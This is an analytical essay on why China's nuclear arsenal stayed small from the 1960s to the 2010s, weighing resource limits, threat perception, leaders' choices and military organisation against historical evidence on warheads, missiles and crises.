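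A missile can also carry several warheads if they are light. MIRVs need a "bus", a platform that changes course slightly before it releases each warhead, which takes up part of the payload. FAS puts the DF-5A's payload at 3,200 kilograms. If the bus weighed 800 kilograms, the missile could carry four warheads of 600 kilograms each, including their heat shields, or eight of 300. FAS suggested six warheads of 600 kilograms, but these would weigh 3,600 kilograms even without a bus. They would just fit if the payload were 3,900 kilograms, the figure that CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives for the DF-5.

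China began research on MIRVs as early as 1970. In 1981 it put three satellites into orbit with one rocket, and many Western observers wrongly concluded that it had mastered MIRVs. The launch did not test a bus, and one of the satellites was attached to the rocket's second stage. In November 1983 China started a programme to put several warheads on the DF-5, but technical difficulties stalled it.

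### Persecution at the weapons bases

Chinese warhead designers progressed very quickly at first. Hui Zhang's history of China's hydrogen bomb in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes three tests in 1966 and 1967 that led to a working design without foreign help. The last came 32 months after China's first nuclear test, while the United States took more than seven years to get from its first nuclear test to a hydrogen bomb.

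According to Zhao, political campaigners in the Cultural Revolution persecuted roughly 80 per cent of the managers and about 90 per cent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians at the nuclear bases between 1969 and 1971. Wu Jilin, the director of the research and manufacturing base in Qinghai, was killed, as were many of the programme's most capable experts.

Shijie Wei, a physicist at the base, later wrote an autobiographical novel about his 26 years in the programme. Interrogators detained him and many colleagues and accused them of inventing secret groups for assassination and sabotage. Zhao warns against reading every episode as history but finds that the main events match the available records.

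The campaign did its worst damage when China most wanted weapons, in the years when Mao feared a Soviet attack and military investment was at its peak. Nobody has worked out how many years it delayed the programme. Some work continued. The DF-3 entered service and the DF-5 made its first flight in 1971. But the programme lost so many of its leading people that it must have lost time on difficult design work. In 1975 Deng, Marshal Ye Jianying and Zhang Aiping tried to calm the factional fighting in the nuclear and missile industries, but Deng fell from power again late that year.

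This damage supports the Means explanation because it contributed to China's lack of expertise in the 1970s. Mao had allowed people to attack the experts, but he did not do this to keep the arsenal small, so it is not evidence of restraint.

### How good did the warheads become?

China carried out few nuclear tests. Fravel and Medeiros count 45 from 1964 to 1996, less than 3 per cent of the American and Soviet total, and Zhao's review of Hui Zhang's book gives 46. With so few tests, designers had to learn a lot from each one. They changed one part of the problem at a time, and in the 1980s their guideline was "limited objectives, advanced technologies".

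Making warheads smaller was much harder than making the first hydrogen bomb. Yu Min, one of the leading designers, had worked on a smaller primary, the bomb's first stage, since the early 1970s. A test succeeded, but by 1976 he still did not think the design was suitable for a weapon. Yu compared the work to approaching the edge of a cliff, because the designers did not know how small they could make the primary before it failed to set off the second stage.

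In 1986, after ten years of research, Yu reported that the team still had to turn its results into usable weapons. Ray thinks a large underground test in June 1987 completed the smaller warhead for the DF-5. Eleven more tests from 1990 to 1996 were probably for the next generation of missiles. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) also concluded that China wanted smaller, more powerful warheads before a test ban stopped the work.

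Outsiders long thought the results were modest. In 2004 Jeffrey Lewis estimated that Chinese warheads from about 1990 weighed around 500 kilograms and had yields of hundreds of kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT). *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (Zhang 2025) used new Chinese sources to argue that the designs were much better than outsiders had thought. The details in the table come from *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (Schneider 2026), which cites Zhang's book page by page. Zhang made up the name "5×5" because he did not know the Chinese one.

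| Warhead | Weight | Yield | Intended missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's estimate for about 1990 | about 500 kg | hundreds of kilotons | – |
| "535", tested in 1992 | 210 kg | 425 kilotons | DF-31 |
| "5×5", developed 1992–96 | 95 kg | 95 kilotons | DF-41 |

Both new designs boost the primary with a little deuterium and tritium gas, which lets designers shrink it. Zhang rates the 535 as 80 per cent as efficient as the W88, one of the most advanced US warheads. Part of the gap with Lewis's figure may come from different definitions of weight, because including the casing and heat shield gives a higher figure than counting the explosive device alone.

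Schneider, a former Pentagon official who favours renewed American testing, thinks China probably based these designs on stolen American secrets. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing information on the W88 warhead. Zhang largely denies that espionage helped. His case depends on Chinese accounts, and Ray points out that the designers' biographies all stress self-reliance and began to appear soon after the accusation. The dispute makes little difference to explaining the arsenal's size, since China had the designs by 1996 either way.

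The older view that China's warheads were heavy and crude is therefore probably accurate for the 1970s and much of the 1980s, but not for the 1990s. In *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications*, Zhang (2025) concludes that more Chinese missiles could carry several warheads than analysts had believed. Yet China waited more than twenty years after the 535 test to show a DF-5 with MIRVs, and according to CSIS it had only about ten in 2016, each with three warheads. The weight of the warheads cannot explain so long a wait, though the bus or the guidance may have caused further delays.

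### The neutron bomb

In June 1977 the Washington Post revealed American plans for a neutron bomb. The Soviet Union denounced the weapon, while the Chinese press reported it calmly. That September Zhang Aiping published a poem in the People's Daily with the line "Neutron bombs are not difficult". China's weapons designers received orders to start research on the neutron bomb the same year. In 1980 Zhang told a visiting American physicist that China needed to "bowl neutron bombs over the Soviet border".

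Several designers objected to the order to develop a neutron bomb. They were already struggling to make smaller warheads, money was short, and one physicist thought that tanks with special armour would survive the weapon. They obeyed, but combined the project with their work on smaller warheads, because both needed a small primary. Five tests from 1982 to 1984 established the principles.

China then paused all nuclear testing for 30 months. Zhang Aiping, the neutron bomb's main champion, retired from the Central Military Commission in September 1985. In 1986 the bomb's designers warned Deng that the superpowers might soon agree to ban tests, and the Party leadership gave them money to finish their work. The bomb passed its final test on 29 September 1988, but Ray found no evidence that China ever deployed it.

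Liu Huaqiu, who had taken part in the testing programme, argued in print that year that the weapon contradicted China's no-first-use policy and that China did not need to limit blast damage on an almost empty border. He also argued that producing it in quantity would take too much plutonium and tritium, and that precise conventional weapons would serve the same purpose more cheaply. He still wanted China to master the design and keep it as a "technology reserve".

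Liu's point about materials partly supports the Means explanation. Half of the tritium in a weapon decays in about twelve years, so a force of neutron bombs would have needed regular supplies, and China had just closed the Jiuquan reactor, which had made some of its tritium. But his other objections would also apply to a rich country. Ray also doubts that worry about giving field commanders control of the weapons was a sufficient reason. Mobile missiles raised the same problem, and China dealt with it by storing their warheads separately.

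The two types of tactical warhead that Deng's government cancelled are weaker evidence of restraint, because they were still in development and might have failed anyway. China may also have had a few other battlefield weapons. In 1973 or 1974, American intelligence spotted launch sites for short-range missiles along the likely Soviet invasion routes, though probably with no more than ten launchers.

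China treated missiles for striking cities very differently. Hui Zhang reports that after the 1969 border clashes, China rushed the DF-3's warhead into production before the proof test. It put the DF-5 into silos the year after its first full-range flight, although one of the two test missiles may have missed badly. Leaders accepted imperfect technology because they wanted some ability to retaliate quickly. They had much less interest in weapons for fighting a nuclear war.

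### Better missiles or more of them

Poor technology alone should have made the arsenal larger, because a country needs more missiles when fewer of them would survive an attack. With enough money, China could have made up for its missiles' vulnerability by building more of them, but it did not.

China may have preferred to wait for better missiles, because engineers and test equipment were scarce and a missile that would soon be obsolete was a poor use of them. FAS suggests that building earlier missiles while developing the DF-5 may have stretched China's capacity to the limit, leaving little for the DF-4, which might not have been very effective. This is a good explanation for the small force of the 1970s, but it is less convincing for the 1980s, when the DF-5 was finished and the older designs were well understood.

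By then China could make missiles in larger numbers. In the late 1980s it sold Saudi Arabia several dozen DF-3s with conventional warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *China Increases Its Missile Forces While Opposing U.S. Missile Defense* cites a 1997 Pentagon report that China could build "as many as a thousand" new ballistic missiles within a decade. That figure can't be used to estimate how many ICBMs China could have made, because short-range missiles are much easier to build.

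More regional missiles would have helped China against the Soviet Union, its main enemy after 1969, although they would not have threatened Washington and would have shared the weaknesses of the existing ones. The DF-3 could reach cities in the Soviet Far East, and the DF-4 could reach European Russia. China built an estimated 30 DF-4s, but American analysts believed it had only four in place by 1984, and according to one report, even those had no warheads.

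## Did the arsenal's size follow the enemy China expected to fight?

The DF-4 was the first Chinese missile that could reach Moscow. Yet fifteen years after the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites, China had deployed perhaps four DF-4s. If the Threat explanation is right, China's leaders either did not expect a Soviet attack or thought they could deter one with very few missiles.

### Hui Zhang's case

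Hui Zhang's article of December 2026 is the newest full statement of the Threat explanation, and it draws on Chinese sources that Western scholars have seldom used. He argues that China's leaders have always sized and shaped the nuclear force against the country they saw as their main enemy. In the 1960s they planned against both superpowers, and after 1969 mainly against the Soviet Union. In the 1980s they judged the force sufficient because it could strike back at Soviet cities, though it had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was nearly an ally by then. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main enemy, and during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16 they decided on a much larger force.

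An internal summary of a speech by Xi supports the last step. According to The Japan Times (2024), Xi told the Second Artillery in December 2012 to plan for "military intervention by a powerful enemy". He also called the missile force a pillar of China's status as a great power, which is a different reason for wanting more missiles.

Zhang's most specific evidence for the early years is the missile plan of 1965. He reports what each missile was for:

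| Missile | Soviet targets | American targets |
|---|---|---|
| DF-2A | Soviet Far East | bases in South Korea and Taiwan |
| DF-3 | cities | bases in Japan and the Philippines |
| DF-4 | Moscow | bomber base on Guam |
| DF-5 | – | continental United States |

The planners clearly had particular enemies in mind, but they may have chosen targets to match the ranges they expected. Each missile had a longer range than the one before, and engineers would probably have built them in that order anyway. A list of targets also does not show how many missiles of each type China needed.

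### The American threat in the 1960s

Zhang traces China's 1955 decision to build the bomb to the nuclear threats its leaders felt they had faced during the Korean War and the crises over Taiwan. For the next decade the United States was the enemy they feared most. By mid-1964 Mao was also worried about the Soviet Union and told the Politburo to "prepare for war on two fronts".

In those years, China's DF-2 missile could threaten nearby American bases, but China could not strike the American mainland until 1981, about ten years after Mao had begun to mend relations with Washington. In the meantime, China relied on its size. Gerson (2010) recounts in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Zhou Enlai warned the United States through Pakistan's foreign minister in 1965, after the Americans had stepped up the war in Vietnam. Zhou said that if they bombed China, it might answer on the ground wherever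 it chose, because "a war has no boundaries".

China's orders in this period followed the threat. In March 1964 the nuclear ministry began looking for sites for a second set of plants, which had to be "near mountains, scattered and concealed", according to Hui Zhang's 2017 study of fissile material. The 1965 missile plan came soon after the American escalation in Vietnam. But we can't tell from the size of the arsenal in the 1960s whether the threat mattered, because China was already building about as many weapons as its few plants allowed.

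### The crisis of 1969

In 1965 the Soviet Union had 14 divisions near the Chinese border, and only two were ready for combat. By 1969 it had between 27 and 34 divisions there, totaling some 280,000 men, and about half of the divisions were ready. From 1967 it also deployed nuclear missiles there with a range of 500 miles.

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, and 31 Soviet border guards died in the fighting. Gerson thinks Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union by showing that it could not bully China. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression. Their troops fought back on the island on 15 March, and the leaders then offered talks while hinting that they might use nuclear weapons.

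At first China's leaders were not very alarmed. In July four marshals whom the leadership had asked to study the danger of war reported that a major Soviet attack was unlikely in the foreseeable future. Then on 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the border of Xinjiang. Five days later a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch in Washington what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August the head of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments about such a strike.

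China's leaders now took the threat seriously. On the same day they set up a group to prepare for evacuating cities and dispersing industry, and told people in major cities to dig shelters and store supplies. The next day they ordered a general mobilisation in the border provinces. In September they agreed to meet the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport, but afterwards noticed that he had never ruled out a nuclear strike. They came to suspect that the border talks planned for 20 October were a cover for a surprise attack. Mao left for Wuhan, and most of the other leaders left Beijing or moved into bunkers west of the city.

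On 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered the Second Artillery to prepare for launch. This is the only time China is known to have put its nuclear forces on full alert. Lin's order included the DF-3, although none was yet operational. The CIA believed that China then had fewer than ten DF-2s and a handful of bombers able to deliver nuclear weapons.

Mao did not think this was enough. In November 1968 he told an Australian communist that China was "in a sense, still a non-nuclear power", and that if it had to fight it would have to use conventional weapons. The marshals also described the nuclear force as still under development. So in 1969 China had not reached whatever number Mao meant by "a few".

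### What China built in response

The clearest nuclear response to the Soviet threat was the plutonium reactor at Guangyuan, but the government decided to build it before the fighting began. According to Hui Zhang, the Soviet occupation of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 helped persuade Beijing that it could not wait for the slow work at Plant 816. The ministry began looking for a site that October, and the government approved the project in February 1969, a month before the ambush. The crisis then added urgency, and in May Zhou approved a notice to rush construction.

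In July Lin Biao had proposed moving the existing reactor at Jiuquan to Sichuan. The reactor's scientists replied that the move would destroy it, and Zhou told them to leave it in place and produce more.

This sequence fits the Threat explanation well. Leaders saw a growing danger, ordered more production, and got it a few years later. But they built Guangyuan as a backup in case a Soviet strike destroyed Jiuquan. A second reactor would have been useful even if they wanted no more warheads than one reactor could supply. So their fear of attack is better evidence that they wanted to keep producing plutonium than that they wanted a much larger arsenal.

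China's arsenal grew quickly at first, more than tripling between 1970 and 1973, but growth later slowed. By the higher estimates, it rose by less than a quarter from 1975 to 1985, while the Soviet stockpile doubled. The figures are too rough to date the slowdown exactly, but it seems to have come just as plutonium was becoming plentiful.

The Threat explanation has the most difficulty accounting for the 1970s. The Soviet Union remained China's main enemy throughout the decade and kept large forces on the border, so a government that sized its arsenal to the danger should have used the new plutonium to build many more warheads.

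Some of the delay had other causes. Factories needed years to turn orders into missiles, and political campaigns had removed many of the best engineers. Mao also tried to reduce the danger by improving relations with the United States, which may have been worth more to him than another fifty missiles. In 1969 American officials had decided to stay neutral between China and the Soviet Union, but Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, already wanted to lean towards China. After Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, Soviet planners had to consider how Washington would react to an attack on China.

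But if leaders can meet a threat with diplomacy, shelters and a large army, the number of warheads they build depends on both the threat and what they think extra warheads would add.

### Deng expects no great war

In December 1978 the Party leadership turned from preparing for war to developing the economy. Hui Zhang attributes the change to Deng's judgment that there would be "no large world wars within the next twenty years", which replaced Mao's view that China must prepare for one. Four months later the nuclear ministry proposed shifting to civilian work, and the cuts in production soon followed.

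The timing of the production cuts fits the Threat explanation better than the others. Production fell soon after the reactors reached their highest output, whereas the Means explanation predicts a fall when plutonium was hard to make. The cuts also began before the DF-5 was in service, and about five years before Zhang Aiping told the Central Military Commission that China had achieved the power to strike back. This counts against the Choice explanation, that China stopped because it had enough.

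Hui Zhang writes that China stopped making fissile material once its leaders judged the force sufficient against Soviet cities. That fits the final closure of the reactors in the mid-1980s, but not the large production cuts around 1980. If China already had enough plutonium by 1979 for every missile it planned to build, it could have cut production before the missiles were ready. This would be consistent with the Choice explanation and is plausible, but no published plan gives the number of missiles.

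Deng was optimistic even though the Soviet Union was not obviously retreating. China fought Vietnam, a Soviet ally, early in 1979, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. Anyone who judged the danger by Soviet actions might have expected China to produce more plutonium in 1980. The Threat explanation therefore works only if the arsenal's size followed the leaders' own reading of the danger, which makes the explanation harder to test. Deng badly wanted to spend money on the economy, and a forecast of twenty years' peace gave him a good reason to do so.

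Some evidence suggests that Deng's forecast was more than an excuse. According to Meyskens, Deng came to support the Third Front in 1964, when war with the United States began to look likely. He had put military preparation ahead of his economic plans then, and might have done so again in 1980 if he had expected a Soviet attack. But his forecast applied to tanks and aircraft as much as to warheads, so it explains why China cut military production when it did, but not why it was content with about 200 warheads.

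### How a few missiles could deter a superpower

An attacker who wants to destroy a small nuclear force has to do two things: find every missile, and destroy each one before its crew can launch it. Let q be the chance that the attacker has found them all, k the chance of destroying each missile it has found, and n the number of missiles. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a strike that leaves nothing to retaliate with is:

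q × kⁿ

Suppose China has 10 missiles, the attacker has a 70 per cent chance of having found them all, and it destroys each one it finds with 95 per cent probability. The chance of complete success is 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 42 per cent. If the attacker assigns more warheads to each target and raises that probability to 99 per cent, the chance of complete success rises to 63 per cent. But without better intelligence it can't exceed 70 per cent, however many warheads the attacker uses against the missiles it knows about.

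So a superpower's huge arsenal was less useful against China than it looked. China is very large, with many mountains in which to hide missiles, and it kept their number secret. An attacker that did not know the total could never be sure it had found every missile. Strategists call this doubt first-strike uncertainty.

The surviving weapons also have to reach something the enemy values. In 1969 China's missiles could reach cities in the Soviet Far East but not Moscow. China could threaten more with its army, because Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and the railway connecting them to the rest of the Soviet Union all lay close to the border.

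American analysts at the time thought uncertainty about a first strike would restrain the Soviet Union. The State Department argued that Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon, and that China could rebuild afterwards. But Gerson found that most Soviet military specialists did not fear nuclear retaliation, because they thought China's force was too small and vulnerable to survive a first strike. They feared an endless war against hundreds of millions of people. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled a senior officer arguing that a few nuclear weapons would "hardly annihilate" a country of China's size.

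Chinese leaders relied on the same fear. At Beijing airport, Zhou warned Kosygin that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. Gerson also found no evidence that Soviet leaders ever seriously considered a nuclear strike, so they may not have needed deterring. The 1969 crisis is therefore poor evidence that a few missiles can deter a superpower. The argument is stronger for the 1980s, when China's missiles could reach European Russia and it had more of them to hide.

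A small arsenal may have protected China in another way. Zhou reminded Kosygin that the Soviet Union knew how limited China's nuclear capability was, implying there was no need to attack China. China carried out two nuclear tests within a week that September but did not announce them until October, and its press hardly mentioned them, although it had celebrated earlier tests. Gerson thinks the leaders were trying not to provoke Moscow. The National Security Archive (2001), which published declassified American documents on the crisis, also describes Moscow as worried about China's nuclear potential. A rapid build-up might have made a Soviet attack more likely, so a serious threat could give China a reason to build slowly as well as to build more.

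### Enough against whom?

Leaders need a standard for what a force must do before they can judge it "sufficient". In the earlier formula for the number of missiles a country needs, N = R ÷ (s × p), the enemy largely determines s, the share of missiles that survive an attack, and p, the share of survivors that get past the enemy's defences. The enemy also determines how far the missiles must fly. But R, the number of warheads that must reach their targets, depends on how much damage leaders believe will deter that enemy. If Mao had thought that 200 warheads had to reach their targets instead of a handful, China would have needed thousands of missiles against the Soviet Union.

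China's purpose for its nuclear weapons seems to have stayed the same when its expected enemy changed. A Cold War article in JPRS's *China Report*, a series of translations published by the US government, argued that China's reversed view of the two superpowers had not altered the principles of its nuclear force, which remained a means for a weaker country to deter a stronger one. The article raised a different concern, that accurate missiles were changing the all-or-nothing nature of nuclear deterrence by making selective attacks possible. It argued that China's deterrent could not stay credible without better equipment.

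China also did not plan only against its main enemy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes China's strategy in the decades after 1964 as seeking nuclear stability with both superpowers. The DF-5 supports this view. In 1977, years after the United States had stopped being the main threat, the Central Military Commission ordered engineers to finish the missile. The order does not refute Hui Zhang, because the DF-5 could also reach Moscow, but China already had the DF-4 for that.

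In Hui Zhang's account, the United States replaced the Soviet Union as the country China had to be able to hit, but China's standard for an adequate force stayed the same. He argues that after 2011 China's leaders found the old force inadequate by their "long-standing standard of a reliable capacity to strike back".

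## Why did the arsenal stay small after 1990, when China grew rich?

Between 1990 and 2019 China became the world's second-largest economy, while its stock of warheads grew by at most about 30 per cent. China's growing wealth makes these years the best available test of the Means explanation. They also test the Organisational explanation because, as Fravel and Medeiros point out, by the 1990s the military had working research institutes, nuclear specialists and more freedom to discuss strategy.

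### Wealth and warheads

The output figures in the table below are from the World Bank, in current dollars. Defence spending for 2000 and 2010 is output multiplied by the shares of GDP that Heginbotham and colleagues calculated from China's official budgets. The 1990 row uses the World Bank's share, which probably covers more kinds of spending, and the 2019 row uses the budget the government announced that year. The Atomic Archive warhead series given earlier has entries for 1985, 1995 and 2005, so the rows for 1990 and 2000 show the entries on either side. The 2010 warhead figure is Kristensen's count from 2011.

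| Year | Output | Defence spending | Share of output | Estimated warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $0.36 trillion | $9 billion | 2.45% | 222–234 |
| 2000 | $1.2 trillion | $15 billion | 1.23% | 234–235 |
| 2010 | $6.1 trillion | $81 billion | 1.33% | about 240 |
| 2019 | $14.3 trillion | $177 billion | 1.2% | low 200s to 290 |

China's economy grew more than tenfold between 1990 and 2019 after adjusting for inflation, though less than it did in current dollars. Its total annual defence spending rose from about $40 million per warhead in 1990 to more than $600 million per warhead in 2019.

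From 2000 to 2016 the official defence budget stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 per cent of GDP, so it grew roughly in line with the economy. An extra 0.1 per cent of GDP in 2010 would have added about $6 billion, two-thirds of the entire defence budget of 1990. The government could have found that money if it had badly wanted more nuclear weapons.

### The officers who wanted more

China could probably have built a larger force well before it was rich. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (1996), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston concluded that China already had the technical capacity to make its nuclear forces two or three times as large. He started from a rough estimate of 300 strategic warheads, which implies a force of 600 to 900. If the true number was closer to 234, the range falls to about 470 to 700, which is roughly what China's fissile material allowed.

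Johnston thought four things would decide whether China used this capacity: military doctrine, money and technology, China's arms control commitments, and American decisions. He expected the first three to keep favouring modernisation and thought American decisions would be the easiest for outsiders to influence.

In *China's New "Old Thinking"* (1995), Johnston described Chinese military writers who wanted to move to limited deterrence. They wanted more nuclear weapons of every range, accurate enough to hit military targets and mobile enough to survive, and the ability to use them early in a nuclear crisis. Such a force would also need warning satellites and some missile defences. Johnston expected a visible shift in this direction over the following decade or so, though he thought budgets and arms control might hold it back.

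This debate was fairly new. Between 1974 and 1987, the Academy of Military Sciences' journal for officers of regimental rank and above carried very few articles on nuclear strategy, apart from those on stopping a Soviet invasion. In the restricted publications he read from later years, Johnston found nobody who explicitly rejected limited deterrence, but he recognised that the doctrine in more secret documents might differ.

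Fravel and Medeiros report that China considered limited deterrence and rejected it, because senior civilian leaders and the top nuclear scientists still shaped nuclear strategy. The Second Artillery accepted this arrangement. Its classified textbook, *The Science of Operations of the Second Artillery*, repeatedly describes nuclear policy as a political decision for China's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chickens Talking With Ducks*. The textbook explains how to operate the weapons under that policy and does not question it.

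The leaders also had other priorities. In August 1993 General Liu Huaqing, China's highest-ranking officer, published an account of the country's new military strategy. He judged that China's surroundings were among the most favourable since 1949. He had concluded from the Gulf War that new technology was making old ways of fighting obsolete, and he wanted the armed forces to modernise within what the country could afford.

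In *China's Strategic Missile Programs*, Hua (1998) used Liu's article to argue that Johnston's writers did not represent the military's accepted view. Hua, a researcher at an institute of the state company that made China's missiles, also cited the strategist Cao Lugong. Cao warned that competing with the superpowers would lead China into the trap that had destroyed the Soviet Union, and wanted missile development to concentrate on conventional and tactical weapons.

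But Hua also gave reasons that support the Means explanation. Many of the Second Artillery's missiles were nearing the end of their service lives, it could not afford to replace them all, and work on solid fuel was unfinished. Hua inferred that the possibility of changing China's nuclear strategy "simply does not yet exist". The Jamestown Foundation's *The Future of Chinese Deterrence Strategy* also reports that China lacked the forces to practice limited deterrence. Hua was trying to reassure American readers, and both poverty and peaceful intentions would have helped reassure them, so Hua's testimony can't show which mattered more.

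China's behaviour once it had more money is better evidence of whether it chose to keep the arsenal small. From the mid-1990s the military received large funding increases for modernisation. It rewrote almost all of its doctrine for conventional war, but its new manuals still described only one kind of nuclear campaign, the counterstrike. In 2006 the government published its first official nuclear strategy, which promised "limited development" of nuclear weapons and a "lean and effective" force. A Chinese military text translated by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) strictly limits nuclear deterrence to nuclear threats from nuclear-armed states, a much narrower role than the writers Johnston studied had wanted.

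This episode counts against the Organisational explanation. By the 1990s China had officers who could argue for a larger and more varied force, and some did, but the arsenal hardly grew. A weaker version of the explanation is still possible, because officers could make their case in military journals without having influence over the budget. Heginbotham and colleagues date much of the Second Artillery's rise in influence, including a regular seat for its commander on the Central Military Commission, to the decade or so before 2017.

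### What China bought instead

Much of the new money went into preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. The Second Artillery, which had once handled only nuclear weapons, acquired a growing force of conventional missiles and ran them from the same bases. *Making China's nuclear war plan* (2012) points out that an enemy could not tell whether an incoming Chinese missile was nuclear, and that its reply might destroy nuclear weapons on those bases. By the late 1990s, China had both the money and the engineers to expand its missile forces quickly, but it mostly bought conventional missiles.

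The nuclear force improved more than it grew. The mobile DF-31 missile had a range of about 7,000 kilometres, too short to reach American cities, but the DF-31A could fly about 11,000 kilometres, enough to reach the west coast. Glaser and Fetter (2016) counted about 25 DF-31As and 5 to 10 DF-31s. China also built new submarines and a longer-range missile for them, the JL-2, but the submarine force was not yet fully operational in 2015.

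China's total stayed stable, but many more of its warheads could reach the United States. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) report in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that only about 20 Chinese missiles could reach the continental United States in the mid-1990s, each with one warhead. By 2015 about 40 could, and another 20 could reach Alaska or Hawaii. Because about ten DF-5s now carried three warheads each, China could aim roughly 83 warheads at the United States, about four times as many as twenty years earlier. Over the same period, it came to rely less on the older regional missiles it had built with the Soviet Union in mind.

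This shift fits the Threat explanation, since China was rebuilding its force against a different enemy. It also means China did respond to danger after 1990, although the response barely changed the arsenal's total size. Talmadge (2019), in *The US-China Nuclear Relationship*, judged that China was still mainly trying to make its weapons more survivable and did not seem to be abandoning its no-first-use policy.

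### Why missile defences matter to a small force

A missile defence system tracks an incoming warhead and fires interceptors to destroy it. A country with thousands of warheads can easily overwhelm a few dozen interceptors, but one with a small arsenal may not be able to, especially after a first strike has destroyed most of its warheads.

China's silos were very vulnerable to an American attack. Glaser and Fetter think American intelligence had very probably found all of the roughly 20 DF-5A silos. If so, they calculate a 55 to 95 per cent chance that none of the missiles would survive, and at least a 90 per cent chance that no more than one would. The attack would need only 10 Trident submarine missiles or 40 Minuteman ICBMs.

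The example below therefore leaves out the silos and starts with 25 mobile missiles, the number of DF-31As in 2015. Suppose 40 per cent of them, or ten, survive a first strike. The defender has 40 interceptors and fires four at each warhead. Each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting, so a warhead gets through all four with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. After ten warheads the defender has no interceptors left, and any further warheads get through. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of real systems.

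| | 25 missiles, 1 warhead each | 50 missiles, 1 warhead each | 25 missiles, 3 warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles surviving | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Warheads launched | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Share passing defences | 6% | 53% | 69% |
| Warheads arriving, on average | 0.6 | 10.6 | 20.6 |

The smallest force would land ten warheads if there were no defences, but probably one or none if there were. Glaser and Fetter calculate that ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output.

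Even a mediocre defence can thus nearly eliminate a small force's ability to retaliate after a first strike. But China could restore its original level of retaliation with only a modest number of extra missiles (25 in the example), or by putting several warheads on each existing missile. Decoys, which waste the defender's interceptors, might be cheaper still.

China put its first multiple warheads on the DF-5, its ICBM least likely to survive an attack. These warheads would be useful only if the attacker missed a silo or China launched before the attack arrived. The DF-5 may simply have been the quickest choice, since China was still testing the DF-41, a mobile missile designed to carry several warheads.

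Chinese strategists regarded missile defence as the most serious threat to China's deterrent, according to Cunningham and Fravel, who read more than sixty articles from a Chinese military journal and interviewed military and civilian experts. Few strategists believed that American systems in East Asia were meant only for North Korea. They worried that new radars there would help the United States tell warheads from decoys. Sun Xiangli, a leading Chinese arms control expert, wrote that if such defences grew without limit, China "must consider all kinds of steps to strengthen its nuclear deterrent".

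The Chinese experts were more divided over precise conventional weapons. The United States was developing Conventional Prompt Global Strike, which would let it hit distant targets quickly without using nuclear weapons. Most doubted that the Americans could find enough of China's mobile missiles to disarm it. A minority feared that an American president might be more willing to attack China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons, betting that China would not answer with nuclear ones.

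China's no-first-use pledge made this problem worse, because a nuclear reply to a conventional attack would break it. Experts told Cunningham and Fravel that the government had decided how it would respond to such an attack but would not reveal the decision. Cunningham and Fravel argue that this ambiguity helped China keep a relatively small arsenal while trying to deter conventional attacks on that arsenal. Ambiguity was much cheaper than building more missiles, but it might also have led the United States to doubt the pledge and plan accordingly.

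### How sure was China of being able to retaliate?

Fravel and Medeiros thought that by 2010 China arguably had a credible ability to retaliate against all its nuclear adversaries. But Wu Riqiang modelled attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010 in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), and found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured". He concluded that China set a very low standard for effective deterrence.

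*Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) listed four ways for a country to be sure of retaliating: build a great many weapons, keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea, launch silo-based missiles on warning of an attack, or keep mobile missiles moving at random. China was not fully doing any of these. It normally kept its mobile missiles in garrisons, which an enemy could attack without warning, and crews could launch them only from sites surveyed in advance. A DF-21 unit also needed six vehicles, which made it easier to spot.

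Still, mobile missiles are hard to destroy. Wu notes that the American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War, and there is no evidence that it destroyed a single mobile launcher. An American president could not have counted on more success against China.

If Wu is right, China still accepted serious doubt about its ability to retaliate in 2010, when its defence budget was about nine times that of 1990. The Means explanation does not easily explain this, because the government could clearly have paid for a more certain ability to retaliate. The Choice explanation accounts for it more easily, provided that leaders really thought a risk of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. But by 2017 Heginbotham and colleagues thought China was moving from relying on some risk of retaliation towards a more calculated strategy of assured retaliation,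 which would by itself require more missiles.

### When the superpowers cut their arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 62,000 warheads in their stockpiles in 1985. By 2019 the United States and Russia had about 8,100. These figures exclude retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. In 2022 the United States had 1,750 of those in addition to its stockpile of 3,708, according to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank.

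American and Russian cuts made it far easier for China to catch up, especially once the New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Some American analysts feared that China would "sprint to parity" as the other two reduced their arsenals.

The Union of Concerned Scientists rejected this fear of a rapid buildup in its 2010 survey of China's forces. It counted about 155 warheads for land-based missiles, of which only about 50 could reach the continental United States. Wheeler (2012), in *Nuclear Parity with China?*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, also thought a rapid buildup unlikely, and none occurred in the next several years.

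But the fact that China did not reach parity is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because doing so would have required making more fissile material. China already had enough material for 400 or 500 warheads, so the fact that it did not build that many is stronger evidence.

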